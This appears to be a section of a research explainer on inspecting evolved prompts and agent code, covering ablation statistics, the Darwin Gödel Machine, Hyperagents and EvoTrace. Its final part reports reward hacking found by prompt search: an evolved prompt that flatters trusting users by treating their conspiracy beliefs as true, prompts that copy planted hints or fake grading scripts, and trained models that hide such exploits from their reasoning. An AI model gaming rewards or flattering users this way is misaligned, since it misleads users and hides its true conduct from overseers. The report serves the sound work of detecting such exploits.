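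### What happens inside the model

Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, followed up their earlier work on garbled prompts with a finer measure than "same output or not". They scored each token by how far the model's behaviour moves when it is missing:

influence of token i = d(p, p without token i)

Here d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the previous section. They applied this to 17 open models and to a small model that they had trained on children's stories and whose tokens are all whole words or punctuation marks.

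In most prompts, one token mattered far more than the rest, and it was often a full stop. One garbled prompt for the story model began with "Bee Squeak Dickie" and ended with "dancers." Its full stop had an influence score of 16.2, compared with 2.8 for "Bee", the next most influential token. The plain prompt it imitated also depended most on its full stop. A ranking like this correctly shows which tokens the model relies on, but an inspector can't use it to learn anything about the prompt's subject.

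Full stops and other punctuation were the most influential tokens mainly in base models, which simply continue a text. In models trained to follow instructions, the most influential token was most often a noun. This fits the suspicion that the final token matters less when other text follows the prompt.

The garbled prompts used rarer words than natural ones. Melamed and colleagues could also tell the two kinds apart with high accuracy, using simple classifiers trained on a few of the model's internal activations. In the instruction-trained models, a garbled prompt and its natural counterpart produced similar internal states in the early layers, less similar states in the middle layers, and similar states again in the last few.

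Melamed and colleagues tested whether garbled prompts work through a separate mechanism by switching off the activations that best separated them from natural prompts. In most layers this did about the same damage to both, which suggests that the mechanism isn't separate. An inspector could therefore use the classifier to detect an unnatural prompt, but not to explain what the prompt does. The method also needs access to the model's internals, and none of the models tested had more than 3 billion parameters.

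### When irrelevant instructions work

Early experiments gave reason to doubt the assumption behind ablation that some of a prompt's words matter for a reason. In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) asked models to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and wrote over 30 templates for presenting the pair. Some asked a sensible question, some asked about a different task, and some inserted an irrelevant remark, such as a warning against boiling bonito flakes for too long. Given a few solved examples, models of up to 175 billion parameters learned just as fast from the irrelevant templates as from the sensible ones.

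The model T0++ scored 78% when the question in the template was "Is that grammatically correct?", the same as with one of the proper questions. It would have scored about 53% if it had been judging grammar. But T0++ also had the most training in following instructions, and without solved examples it was the only model that did significantly better with sensible templates than with every other kind.

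Models have since come to make more use of the content of their instructions. In *PROMPT*, Hu, Sandhu and Wasif (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 charts of 61 letter Es and asked which way each one pointed. It got 98.6% right when the prompt included a rule for working out the direction, and 50.1% when it didn't.

Irrelevant text can still work well in a prompt if a search selects it. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) ran an evolutionary search that rejected any prompt with vocabulary from the task. A language model wrote 24 prompts full of rituals, sealed chambers and night watches, then went through three rounds of rewriting the best five into 24 new ones. On Qwen3.5-27B, the prompts the search selected averaged 73.2% over seven benchmarks, compared with 68.0% for PromptWizard, which optimises prompts that do describe the task, and 60.1% for the best standard prompt.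 On three smaller models, the spurious prompts were roughly level with the best alternatives.

These prompts are more relevant than they look, because each one still told the model to answer the question directly and how to format the answer. Those instructions may account for much of the gain. With the standard prompts, Qwen3.5-27B scored only 47% to 83% on GSM8K's school mathematics problems, which is low for a recent model of its size and suggests that many answers were marked wrong because of their format. Similarly, OLMo-3-7B scored 14% on GSM8K with a prompt evolved on a multiple-choice medical test, against 90% with one evolved on GSM8K itself, most likely because the first prompt required a letter as the answer.

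Batorski and colleagues also replaced most of the text in the odd prompts with gibberish, keeping only a little English about answering and format. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen3.5-27B scored 55.2% with the gibberish prompts, 54.4% with the readable odd prompts and 41.1% with the best standard prompt. The scene-setting was evidently not needed for the higher score. Someone inspecting a strange prompt should therefore test the lines about format first, since they are easy to overlook among the stranger text.

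Gibberish prompts were much worse than readable but odd ones at producing one specific bias, which was to make Qwen3.5-27B always choose option A. They succeeded 56.7% of the time, compared with 99.7% for the readable prompts. The search had encouraged phrases such as "the initial path is the only path", so the readable prompts probably contained hints that a suspicious reader could notice.

### Parts that interact

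Removing one part of a prompt at a time reliably measures each part's contribution only if the parts act independently. In the experiment with the letter Es, a plain request without the extra structure scored 74.8%, and the full prompt scored 23.8 points higher. Yet deleting the rule from the full prompt lowered the score by 48.5 points, about twice the whole improvement. The rest of the structure, which included a ban on reasoning aloud, did no harm when the rule was present but lowered the score without it. Hu and colleagues could see this only because they also tested the plain request.

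Repetition causes the opposite error. The GEPA prompt in the previous section gave the same instruction at least four times. Deleting any one copy would probably change nothing because the others would remain, so an inspector could wrongly conclude that the instruction is useless. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes a similar effect among the components of GPT-2. Removing one set of components together with its backups did almost twice as much damage as the separate removals combined.

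Many small influences can also hide from a one-at-a-time test. Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026), in *Model Hypnosis*, put irrelevant material in front of a question, such as a list of ten animals before "Is it right to cause one harm if it prevents five greater harms?" With one list, Qwen2.5-32B was practically certain to answer no. With another, which included a wasp, a rat and a viper, it was practically certain to answer yes. The influence was spread almost evenly over the ten positions. Boix-Adsera and Tessler found similar effects in models of up to 72 billion parameters, and found that the separate influences roughly add up on the scale of log-odds:

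ln( P(yes) / P(no) ) ≈ constant + effect of word 1 + effect of word 2 + …

Suppose ten words each add 0.5 to the log-odds of yes and the constant is zero. Together they give log-odds of 5, or a 99.3% chance of yes. Removing any one word only lowers the chance to 98.9%, so each word looks unimportant, but removing all ten lowers it to 50%. The deletion procedure would label nine of the ten as ignored, because the most likely answer stays yes until the last word is removed. Recording the probability of the answer as well as the answer avoids this mistake.

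A better design is to change many parts at once, at random, and estimate the effect of each part from all the results. Boix-Adsera and Tessler did this with 12,000 random prompts for each combination of model, material and question. The sum of the separate effects typically explained about 75% of the variation, which leaves about a quarter for combinations of words. *PRISM* (2026) combined pairs of instructions to a model that was grading text, and found interactions about a third of the size of the separate effects. Both experiments concern opinions and grades, so effects on factual accuracy may combine differently.

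### How many test items a two-point change needs

Most single edits change accuracy by only a few points, and small tests can't detect that. The right comparison is paired: run both versions of the prompt on the same items and look at the differences item by item. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the standard formula for the number of items:

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

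The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. The change to detect is δ, here 0.02. The variance σ² describes how much the item-by-item differences vary. For right-or-wrong answers it equals the share of items on which exactly one version is right, minus δ². If that share is 10%, then

N = 7.84 × (0.10 − 0.0004) / 0.0004 ≈ 1,950 items

| Items on which exactly one version is right | Items needed to detect two points |
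|---|---|
| 5% | about 970 |
| 10% | about 1,950 |
| 20% | about 3,900 |

An inspector who doesn't yet know that share can use a rule of thumb from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025). When models answer each item once, σ² is usually close to p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy. At 80% accuracy, σ² is about 0.16, so the test needs about 3,100 items. Testing the two versions on different items would take roughly twice as many.

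Few of the tests in this field are that large. By the same rule, a test on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2 can reliably detect only a change of about 14 points or more. The test of the invented refund prompt is also too small. Deleting "if unsure, yes" lost 14 correct answers and gained 6, but chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 12% of the time. Batorski and colleagues added the components of one odd prompt one by one and concluded that its full structure mattered. Scores on their benchmark come in steps of two points, which implies about 50 questions, so only differences of around 20 points or more would be safe to interpret.

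Asking each question several times helps, because part of the noise comes from the model giving different answers to the same question. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example with 198 questions, where asking each one ten times instead of once reduces the smallest detectable change from 13.2 points to 7.5. Further repetition helps less and less, because it can't remove the noise that comes from having too few questions.

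If someone removes twenty useless sentences from a prompt one at a time and tests each removal at the 5% significance level, they should expect about one of the sentences to appear to matter. Using a stricter threshold to correct for the twenty tests nearly doubles the number of test items needed to detect the same effect.

### Parts that matter somewhere else

Even a large, careful ablation measures effects only on the model and test items it used. *PRIME* (2026) removed sections from an optimised prompt and tested each version on models of three sizes. Removing the procedure for checking answers lowered the score of the smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, by 24.9 points, and that of the largest, with 120 billion, by 8.1. A section that seems essential on a cheap model may be nearly redundant on the one the agent uses.

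The riskier mistake is to delete an instruction that looks useless but is a safeguard. In the tests with letter Es, the ban on reasoning aloud made no measurable difference as long as the rule was present. Hu and colleagues then used the same kind of prompt on breast X-rays that they had rotated into four positions. Removing the ban had no effect on three of the positions, but accuracy on images that pointed down fell from 62.5% to 37.5%. That is a difference of only four images out of 16, and Hu and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis to test. If it holds up, someone who had removed the ban because of the letter tests would have made the prompt less accurate on X-rays that pointed down.

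## Reading evolved agent code

A programmer can usually work out what a line of code does without running a language model, because a computer executes it by fixed rules. This makes code easier to inspect than a prompt. Even so, programs evolved in the decades before language models were notoriously hard to read, mainly because random edits filled them with useless code.

### Random edits and bloat

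Genetic programming, which John Koza popularised in the early 1990s, usually treats a program as a tree, with an operation at the top and its inputs as branches. The search makes a new program by swapping random branches between two parent programs, or by replacing a random branch with a newly generated one, regardless of what the branches do.

Suppose the search is looking for a formula that computes x² + x. It might find

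(x × x + x) + (x − x) × (a very long expression)

Because x − x is always zero, the long expression has no effect on the result. Researchers in genetic programming call such code an intron, after the stretches of a gene that do not code for protein. A reader has to notice the zero before they can skip the expression.

Introns accumulate because they protect a program's offspring. If a program consists of 10 working parts, every random edit hits a working part and will probably break it. If it also has 30 introns, three edits in four do no damage. The longer program scores no better, but more of its offspring survive. There are also far more long programs than short ones with any given behaviour, so a blind search tends to drift towards longer programs.

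The usual remedy is a limit on size. The search can reject every child above a fixed length or depth, or it can charge for length:

adjusted fitness = score − c × size

If the length penalty c is 0.01 points per part, a 40-part program that scores 90 ends up with 89.6. A 10-part program with the same score ends up with 89.9, so it ranks higher. If the penalty is too high, it also removes useful code. Twenty extra parts that raise the score by 0.1 would add 0.2 to the penalty, so the search would discard them. The penalty measures only length, so a short program can still be hard to follow.

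### Code that a language model writes

When a language model writes the edits, the code looks much more like ordinary code, with descriptive names, comments and usually a stated purpose. In one example from *code_transformed* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a model renamed the variables `ml` and `mlt` to `max_length` and `current_length`.

Code with good names can still have complex logic. Xu and colleagues also measured cyclomatic complexity, which for a single function is the number of decision points, such as "if" and "while", plus one. They compared eleven models from 2024 and 2025 on programming-contest problems. All eleven wrote more complex Python than people did, though all but one wrote simpler C and C++ code.

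*Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) compared code from five newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.6, with code that people had written before 2022 for the same 2,735 tasks. The model's version was more readable in 57% of comparisons on functions from real projects and 51% on practice puzzles, so there was little difference overall.

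The human and model code had different faults, though. Two of the researchers reviewed 1,000 pairs and noted the faults in the less readable version. The most common faults in the human code were missing comments (60 cases) and inconsistent style (58). In the models' code they were excessive complexity (48) and redundant comments (24, against 3 in the human code). The models also called unfamiliar library functions without explanation and kept several variables for the same purpose. Someone reading evolved code can therefore expect too many comments on obvious steps and more complexity than the task needs.

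The readability scores came from a formula, which matched human judgements on about three-quarters of 360 test snippets. No function was longer than 100 lines, so the results may not apply to longer programs such as the 1,364-line command tool that Lin and colleagues evolved.

Someone running a search could instruct the editing model to write simpler code. Ye and colleagues found that a bare prompt produced more readable code when they added a description of the desired style or a list of things to avoid. The effect was limited, since all the prompt features they tested explained, in combination, less than 30% of the variation in readability.

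### Agents that program agents

Automated Design of Agentic Systems, or ADAS, is an early system that applies this kind of search to whole agents. An agent called the meta-agent programs new agents, tests them on a benchmark and uses the results to write the next ones. The search never changes the meta-agent.

The Darwin Gödel Machine has no separate meta-agent. The agent that solves coding tasks also edits its own code, in a loop that Zhang and colleagues describe as follows:

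1. Draw a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few children.
2. Have another model, OpenAI's o1, read the parent's code and the log of a task it failed. The model proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a request to a programmer.
3. Have the parent carry out the request on its own code.
4. Test the child on 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, test it on 50 more, and if it is then among the best, on another 140.
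5. Archive every child that runs and can still edit code, whatever its score.

Step 2 is helpful to an inspector because it leaves a written purpose for every edit. Step 1 gives each agent a weight, where a is the share of tasks it solved and n is its number of working children:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has no children gets a selection weight of 0.5. A childless agent that solves 20% gets 0.047, so the search is about ten times less likely to pick it. Once the better agent has four children, its weight falls to 0.1, and the search is only about twice as likely to pick it as the weaker one. The search therefore keeps returning to weaker agents, and the archive grows many branches that people don't need to read to inspect the winning agent.

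After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0% of its SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0% for the starting agent. SWE-bench is a benchmark of real bug reports from Python projects. A separate run on Polyglot, which has tasks in several programming languages, raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. When Zhang and colleagues kept the editing agent fixed, as in ADAS, the gains slowed early. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost around $22,000.

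### Six edits to a coding agent

Zhang and colleagues published the diffs that lead from the starting agent to the best one on SWE-bench. There are six:

| Edit | What it changed |
|---|---|
| 1 | The agent rejects an answer that is empty or changes only test files, and tries again, up to three attempts in all |
| 2 | The agent can view a chosen range of lines instead of a whole file |
| 3 | The agent replaces one exact piece of text with another, provided it occurs only once, instead of overwriting the whole file |
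| 4 | When the conversation grows too long for the model, the agent summarises the older messages and carries on |
| 5 | The agent collects up to three acceptable answers, runs the project's tests on each, and has another model choose the best |
| 6 | The agent sees its earlier answers and their test results before trying again, and the choosing model only breaks ties |

A working Python programmer could probably follow any of these in a few minutes. The functions have plain names such as `is_patch_valid`, and the first three edits come with tests, which are a good place to start. One test checks that a replacement fails if the text occurs three times in the file, so a reader can see the intended behaviour without studying the code.

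A careful reader can also find faults in the diffs. In edit 4, the model wrote that its new function "keeps tool results as is for accuracy", but the code keeps only the last two messages unchanged. Older tool results end up in the summary or disappear, depending on their format. A reader who trusted the description would be wrong about what the agent remembers during a long task.

Edit 1 counts a file as a test only if its path begins with `tests/` or `test_`, or ends with `_test.py`. The astronomy library Astropy keeps its tests in folders deeper inside the package, so an answer that changed only those tests could pass as a real repair. The search had little chance to expose this gap because the first 60 tasks for each agent all came from Django and Sphinx, which keep their tests in a top-level `tests` folder.

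Readers can spot some problems only by reading two edits together. Edit 1 limits the agent to three attempts, and edit 5 requires three acceptable answers without raising that limit, so one failed attempt leaves the agent with at most two answers to choose from.

Edit 5 also looks more inventive than it was. The unchanged lines of the first diff already include the function that chooses between answers, and they show signs of the code for running a project's tests. The starting agent evidently contained both, and the search connected them to the main routine. A reader who sees only the added lines can easily credit the search with parts that people wrote.

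The best Polyglot agent has a more obvious bug. For some languages, it counts every "ok" in the output as a passed test. A failed test that prints "not ok" therefore counts as both a pass and a failure, and the model may receive the wrong pass rate before its next attempt. The bug remained after a later rewrite of the same code, presumably because it seldom changed the final score.

It is much harder to tell from the diffs which edits raised the score. Zhang and colleagues describe two agents whose edits had the same aim but whose scores were far apart. Agent 6 kept the old editing command, added options for changing single lines or words, and scored 23.3%. Agent 24 made the text replacement in edit 3 and scored 40.5%.

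The simpler command may not account for the whole difference in scores. The file identifiers in the diffs show that the two agents started from different versions of the editing tool, and only agent 24's version already had line-by-line viewing. The agents were probably also tested on different numbers of tasks, since 23.3% corresponds to 14 of 60 and 40.5% to 81 of 200.

Another possible cause is a check in agent 6's code. Its tool cancels a line or word edit if the first or last three lines of the file change too much, which could block an ordinary edit such as adding an import at the top. Removing the check and rerunning the benchmark would test this. The written requests are less help here because the paper has them swapped, and the one printed for agent 6 describes the text replacement that agent 24 has.

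Edit 3 produced agent 24, so the first three edits together raised the score from 20.0% to 40.5%, and the last three raised it to 50.0%. By the formula in the previous section, a test of 200 tasks can reliably detect a change of about 10 points. The last three edits combined added 9.5 points, which is at that limit, so nobody could use these scores to rank those three edits individually.

### When the editing procedure also evolves

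In ADAS, and to a lesser extent in the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the procedure that decides what to change. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lets the search edit that procedure too. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which can rewrite both. The search cannot change how agents are scored or, in the main experiments, how parents are chosen.

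To explain a change, a reader also needs the version of the meta agent that made it, just as they would need the mutation-prompt in Promptbreeder. A meta agent is a whole program with its own bugs.

The meta agent can also matter more than the task agent. The researchers evolved hyperagents to predict whether a conference would accept a paper and to design rewards for training a simulated robot. They then moved the hyperagents to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, and let each one make 50 new agents. The grading score rose by 0.62 when they moved only the meta agent and by 0.10 when they moved only the task agent. Someone who read only the task agent would miss most of what made the evolved hyperagents good at producing better agents.

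The published samples of evolved code are easy to read. One hyperagent wrote a class called `PerformanceTracker`, which records each generation's score and computes an "improvement trend", the average of the last five scores minus the average of the five before. The name "improvement trend" could mislead. Consecutive entries in a branching archive may not be parent and child, so the trend can rise simply because the search has moved to a better branch.

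Another hyperagent kept notes for its successors. In one, it recorded that generation 55 judged papers with 63% accuracy but rejected too many, and that generation 64 had 61% accuracy and a better balance. In a later note, it wrote that generation 66 had dropped to 52% and was accepting 94% of papers, and attributed this to an over-correction in generation 65. The acceptance rate makes that diagnosis plausible. The difference between 63% and 61% is much weaker evidence, because it amounts to two papers on a test of 100.

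On paper review, the best agents reached a median score of 0.71, up from zero. The starting agent scored zero only because it did not give its answers in the required format, and random guessing would get about half of the decisions right. An edit that only fixed the format could therefore account for most of the rise, even if the rest of the evolved reviewing procedure is elaborate.

Zhang and colleagues warn that such systems could evolve "far more rapidly than humans can audit or interpret". The individual functions in their samples are clear enough, which suggests that the difficulty would come from the amount of code and its history.

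### What changes over a hundred steps

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of how evolved programs change. In May 2026 the team released EvoTrace, a record of 121 runs and 10,672 distinct programs, and EvoReplay, a tool for rerunning and altering any step. The runs used four search frameworks (OpenEvolve, GEPA, EvoX and ShinkaEvolve) and five language models, with 100 steps per run.

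EvoTrace contains programs that solve problems directly, not agent scaffolds. Six of the problems are mathematical, such as packing circles, and their solutions are in Python. The other ten come from programming contests, with solutions in C++. Scaffolds probably contain fewer numeric constants than these programs, so the figures are only a rough guide to what someone reading agent code will find.

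Bloat was modest. By the end of a run on a mathematics problem, the best program had a median of 1.33 times as many lines and 1.70 times as many numeric constants as the starting program. Contest programs started out long and stayed about the same size.

The mathematics programs grew modestly, but they did so over few edits. The best program was typically only six edits from the start, or four in the contest problems, and the rest of the roughly 100 programs in a run were on other branches. If a program grew by a third every six edits, it would be nearly eleven times its original length after fifty. EvoTrace provides no evidence that growth would continue at that rate, but its 100-step searches are too short to rule it out.

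Pelleriti and colleagues sorted the edits into nine types:

| Type of edit | What it does |
|---|---|
| Hyperparameter tuning | Changes numbers or settings and leaves the method alone |
| Local refinement | Adjusts an existing routine without changing its role |
| Architectural change | Replaces a core part with a different approach |
| Composition | Adds a new part beside the existing ones |
| Efficiency | Computes the same result at lower cost |
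| Bug fix | Corrects an error |
| Pruning | Removes a part |
| Refactor | Rearranges code without changing its behaviour |
| External dependency | Adds or removes an outside library |

A language model assigned the labels, and the first author labelled 200 edits without seeing its answers. The two sets of labels matched exactly for 74.5% of the edits. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck, averaged 0.77 over the nine types:

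kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect, so 0.77 is good. However, the human labeller had helped invent the categories, and the 200 edits came from only three runs. Other programmers might agree with the model less often.

Tuning was the most common type of edit, but it was not the most likely to raise the score. Pelleriti and colleagues measured this with an odds ratio, which is the odds of improvement for edits with a given label divided by the odds for edits without it. The ratio was 3.58 for external dependencies, 1.61 for efficiency and 1.55 for architectural changes. If 20% of other edits raised the score, a ratio of 1.55 would mean that about 28% of architectural changes did. The figure for external dependencies is the least certain because there were only 104 such edits,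 and they were the only type on which the model and the human labeller did not agree well.

Tuning still contributed to the final best programs, and it was 1.27 times as common in their lineages as among all edits. A reader who skips changes to numbers would therefore miss a good part of what the search did.

The labels are also hard to use as explanations because about two-thirds of the edits have more than one. For example, one diff removed the last phase of a program and changed several settings, and the score rose by 0.067. The diff doesn't show whether the removal or the new settings caused the increase.

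Another example shows why a reader should also check the parent's score. An edit moved a definition earlier in a C++ program, which looks like tidying, but the score rose by 9,248. C++ generally requires a definition to come before the code that depends on it, so the parent probably did not compile and scored nothing. If so, the edit only allowed the existing method to run.

### Wins that come from constants or chance

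A long history can contain a lot of repetition. In a typical EvoTrace run, about 30% of the lines that the search added had been in the same lineage before and been deleted. The median gap between deletion and return was five steps, and the share grew over the course of the run in 118 of the 121 runs. In one run, a line that set a cooling rate to 0.99992 disappeared, came back, disappeared again and came back again within 14 steps. (The cooling rate controls how quickly the program stops accepting changes for the worse.)

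The paper's main text describes the returning lines as identical to the deleted ones, but according to its appendix, the 30% also includes lines that differ only in numbers, comments or spacing. Either way, an inspector should compare the final program with the starting one before reading the intermediate steps, because changes that cancel out do not appear in that diff.

Pelleriti and colleagues then tested how much breakthroughs depend on chance. For each of 36 moments when a run reached a new best score, they gave a model the same prompt ten more times. Nearly all the new programs ran, but almost none was identical to the original. Their median score was 0.76 of the original's.

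Pelleriti and colleagues conclude that the same prompt broadly reproduces the gain through a different program. The 0.76 figure is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because it compares total scores rather than improvements. If a parent scored 70 and the breakthrough scored 100, a replay that scored 76 would have 0.76 of the breakthrough's score but only a fifth of the gain. In one of the published examples, the replays reached 0.96 of the breakthrough's score, yet the researchers classed them as a return to the parent.

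Still, the replays almost never reproduced the original program, so the details of a winning program depend partly on luck, as does the wording of a winning prompt. There may be no good explanation for why the program uses a particular loop or threshold.

To measure the role of constants, Pelleriti and colleagues separated each program into its structure s and its list of constants θ. They kept the structure of an intermediate program fixed and looked for better constants with Bayesian optimisation, a method that uses the results so far to choose which values to try next. The difference from the search's own best score is the tuning gap:

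tuning gap = best score of the whole run − best score from tuning s(θ)

A large gap would mean that later changes to the structure were valuable. A gap of zero or less would mean that someone could have stopped the search early and adjusted the numbers.

Tuning the programs' constants took little computation. A language model picked out the constants, usually about six, and an optimiser tried 24 sets of values for them. This improved 22 of 36 intermediate programs. Pelleriti and colleagues compared 15 tuned programs with the best scores from the runs that produced them, and 13 matched or beat those scores. On one geometry problem, the full search reached a score of 0.521, while tuning an intermediate program reached 0.886.

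The result fits the growth in numeric constants, and it suggests that much of the later part of a mathematics run is an inefficient way to adjust numbers. However, the sample is only fifteen programs, and the comparison covers only mathematics. A reader could understand every line of a program tuned this way and still not know why 0.99992 works better than 0.99988, because that depends on how the number interacts with the test.

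High scores may also fail to carry over to new cases. The contest problems have public tests, which guided the search, and private tests, which were not used in it. Pelleriti and colleagues scored 30 combinations of run and problem on both. On the private tests, the final program scored higher than the starting program in nine cases, lower in nine, and the same in twelve. Most of the losses were small, but three exceeded 200 points on the contest's rating scale.

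Results on the same problem could differ sharply between frameworks. In one case, OpenEvolve's and ShinkaEvolve's programs both improved on the public tests, but on the private tests OpenEvolve's gained 1,606 rating points while ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610. Pelleriti and colleagues state that two of the four frameworks overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, but their table of counts shows three.

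### An order for reading

An inspector who has the archive can use these results to decide what to read first:

1. Trace the shortest path from the starting program to the variant. In EvoTrace this was usually four to six edits out of about 100. If the search combines two parents, follow both. Compare the two ends of the path directly as well, so that changes which later edits undid drop out.
2. Read the diffs that raised the score, largest rise first, and check each rise against the noise of the test. If the parent scored zero, find out whether it ran at all and whether its answers had the right format. Use the stated purpose of an edit as a guide to the code, and check it line by line where it matters.
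3. Undo those edits in the final variant, one at a time and in combination, and run the test again. Treat the constants as a separate group: put them back to their starting values while keeping the new structure, then do the reverse. If the new constants give most of the gain with the old structure, the new structure needs less explanation. Repeat the comparison on tasks that the search never used.
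4. Read the rest of the code, including the parts that people wrote. Edits with no effect on the score belong here, and so do rules for handling errors, limits on attempts, and any code that deletes files or connects to a network. The benchmark may never have exercised them.

For the best SWE-bench agent, a reader following this order would start with the first three edits, which account for about two-thirds of the gain. The reader would reach the false description in edit 4 only in the last step, because the test could barely detect the combined effect of the group containing that edit.

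## Checking whether a high score was honestly earned

An inspector can understand every line of a variant and still not know whether it deserves its score. The refund prompt was perfectly readable, yet it gained its eight points from a lopsided test. To find such gains, an inspector has to keep two quantities apart. The proxy reward is the score that the search used, and the true reward is how well the variant does what people want from it. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, writes the average proxy reward as Ĵ and the average true reward as J, and gives the typical sign of trouble between an old version and a new one:

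Ĵ(new) > Ĵ(old), but J(new) < J(old)

An exploit can raise the score while real performance falls or stays the same, so the absence of a decline doesn't prove that a gain was honest. The archive usually contains the score, Ĵ, for every variant, but nobody can measure real performance, J, exactly. Even an approximation takes expert reviewers or a separately written test, which usually cost more than reading the prompt or code. Reading first therefore makes sense, as long as the inspector knows what reading can miss.

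### Prompts that state their own exploits

Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, asked whether a prompt search that learns to cheat will write the cheating down. They built three rewards with deliberate flaws:

| Setting | Task | What the reward favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Hinted questions | Answer multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Half of them include a hint that points to a wrong answer | Following the hint if there is one, and answering correctly otherwise |
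| Targeted sycophancy | Reply to simulated users with false or speculative ideas. "Memories" of past chats show whether each user checks AI advice or follows it uncritically | Agreeing with the trusting users |
| Word chains | Build a chain such as ROCK, ROLL, DICE ("rock and roll", "roll the dice") and then criticise it | Insisting that the chain is sound, because the grader reads the criticism and may reject any link it faults |

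For each reward, Biddulph and Carroll used GEPA to evolve a system prompt. They also trained models on the same rewards with reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights rather than its prompt. Nobody can read a strategy from the weights, so people usually look for cheating in the reasoning the model writes before answering. This often fails because models trained this way can exploit a reward without revealing it in their reasoning, as Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) note in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*.

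Biddulph and Carroll compared evolved prompts with trained models that cheated about as often. They checked whether the prompts described the exploit and whether the trained models mentioned it in their written reasoning. In all three settings, a "significant majority" of the prompts that caused frequent cheating described the exploit, while the trained models mentioned it less consistently. In the sycophancy setting, the trained models sometimes admitted that they didn't believe the user's ideas, but they very rarely mentioned treating trusting and sceptical users differently.

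Biddulph and Carroll's choice of tasks favoured the prompts, because a model can cheat at those tasks without any written reasoning. They acknowledge that cheating on programming tasks usually does show up in written reasoning, because it takes planning. A search over coding agents might therefore show a smaller difference.

Even so, a prompt has a practical advantage over written reasoning in any setting. The same prompt applies to every answer, so an inspector can read it once. Written reasoning covers only one answer, so an inspector who reads a sample may miss an exploit that the model uses on rare inputs.

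### A prompt for two kinds of user

The evolved sycophancy prompt is about as explicit as an inspector could hope for. It opens by telling the model how to "maximize reward", and the method is a reply that "pivots entirely based on the user's history of trust or skepticism". The model must first search the user's memories for signs of one type or the other:

- A "Skeptic" consults doctors, lawyers or other professionals and checks facts. The prompt assigns this user the reality "Science/Materialism" and tells the model to debunk the suspicion.
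- A "Believer" follows advice as given and relies on "blind trust". This user gets the reality "Conspiracy/Magic", and the model must treat the suspicion as objectively true.

The rest is mostly style rules on bold text, headings, greetings and paragraph length, followed by two sample replies. One tells a sceptic, in effect, that there is no evidence the bathroom tiles are tracking them, and the other assures a believer that industrial surveillance is a documented reality.

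Biddulph and Carroll then shortened the prompt with an automatic form of ablation, which removes whole instructions that do not contribute to the reward. It removed all the formatting rules. It kept the descriptions of the two users, the opening phrase for each, the subjects to cite (psychology and stress for sceptics, covert surveillance and quantum mechanics for believers) and an instruction to give professional-sounding advice that fits "the chosen reality".

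Shortening also removed the lines that ordered the model to debunk or validate, including the claim that the believer's suspicion is objectively true. These lines were some of the clearest evidence of the exploit, but they were probably unnecessary for the score because the headings and opening phrases had the same effect. The exploit is still obvious in this shortened prompt. However, a method that preserves only the score could delete a plain statement of an exploit and keep a subtler line with the same effect, so an inspector should read the full prompt before the shortened one.

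The next step, which Biddulph and Carroll call sanitisation, removes the exploitative instructions and leaves the others. Applied to the shortened prompt, it deletes both descriptions of users and everything about believers. What remains tells the model to state that there is no scientific evidence, to cite psychology, neuroscience, stress and fatigue, and to make recommendations such as therapy. (Biddulph and Carroll combined the two steps only for this illustration. In the experiments they ran them separately.)

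Sanitising generally lowered the proxy reward, raised the true reward and reduced the rate of cheating. This is the reverse of the warning sign above and good evidence that the deleted lines were the exploit and that some of the remaining lines were useful. In the experiments a language model deleted the lines, but a person could do it by hand, since each search produces only one prompt.

The cleaned prompt would still be a poor choice for public use. It tells the model there is no evidence for the user's suspicion, whatever the suspicion is. The test could not penalise this, because all the simulated users had false or speculative ideas. A real user who suspects a gas leak may be right, and a reply about stress and therapy could be dangerous. Removing a known exploit makes a prompt's score more trustworthy on the test that revealed the exploit, but the remaining instructions can still suit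 that test too closely.

### What the prompts left out

In a few cases, the sanitising model deleted the main description of an exploit but left wording that still caused some cheating. In the hinted-question setting, one leftover line was "You are a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script". Some hints were fake Python scripts that appeared to grade the answer, and the model copied the script's answer more often with this line in its prompt. In the sycophancy setting, an instruction to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "RFID" tended to make the model support users' beliefs with pseudoscience. Sample replies can have the same effect, since they show the behaviour without describing it.

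Cheating fell in all of these cases but did not stop. Biddulph and Carroll think a person could probably notice such odd lines and work out whether they are exploits. That is plausible for the grading script, which has no place in a prompt for answering questions. The list of jargon is harder to recognize as an exploit, because it looks like style advice and its harmful effect depends on how the model responds to the words.

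A prompt may also omit an exploit because the model uses it without being told to. In an early version of the word-chain task, the user's message asked the model to judge each phrase "with a ruthlessly critical eye", but the model often wrote no criticism at all, even before the search began. It was already avoiding admissions that the grader would have punished, so the evolved prompt did not necessarily mention the exploit. Biddulph and Carroll fixed this by asking the model for as many reasons as possible why each phrase might be invalid. An inspector can check for the problem by running the starting version and looking for the same behaviour.

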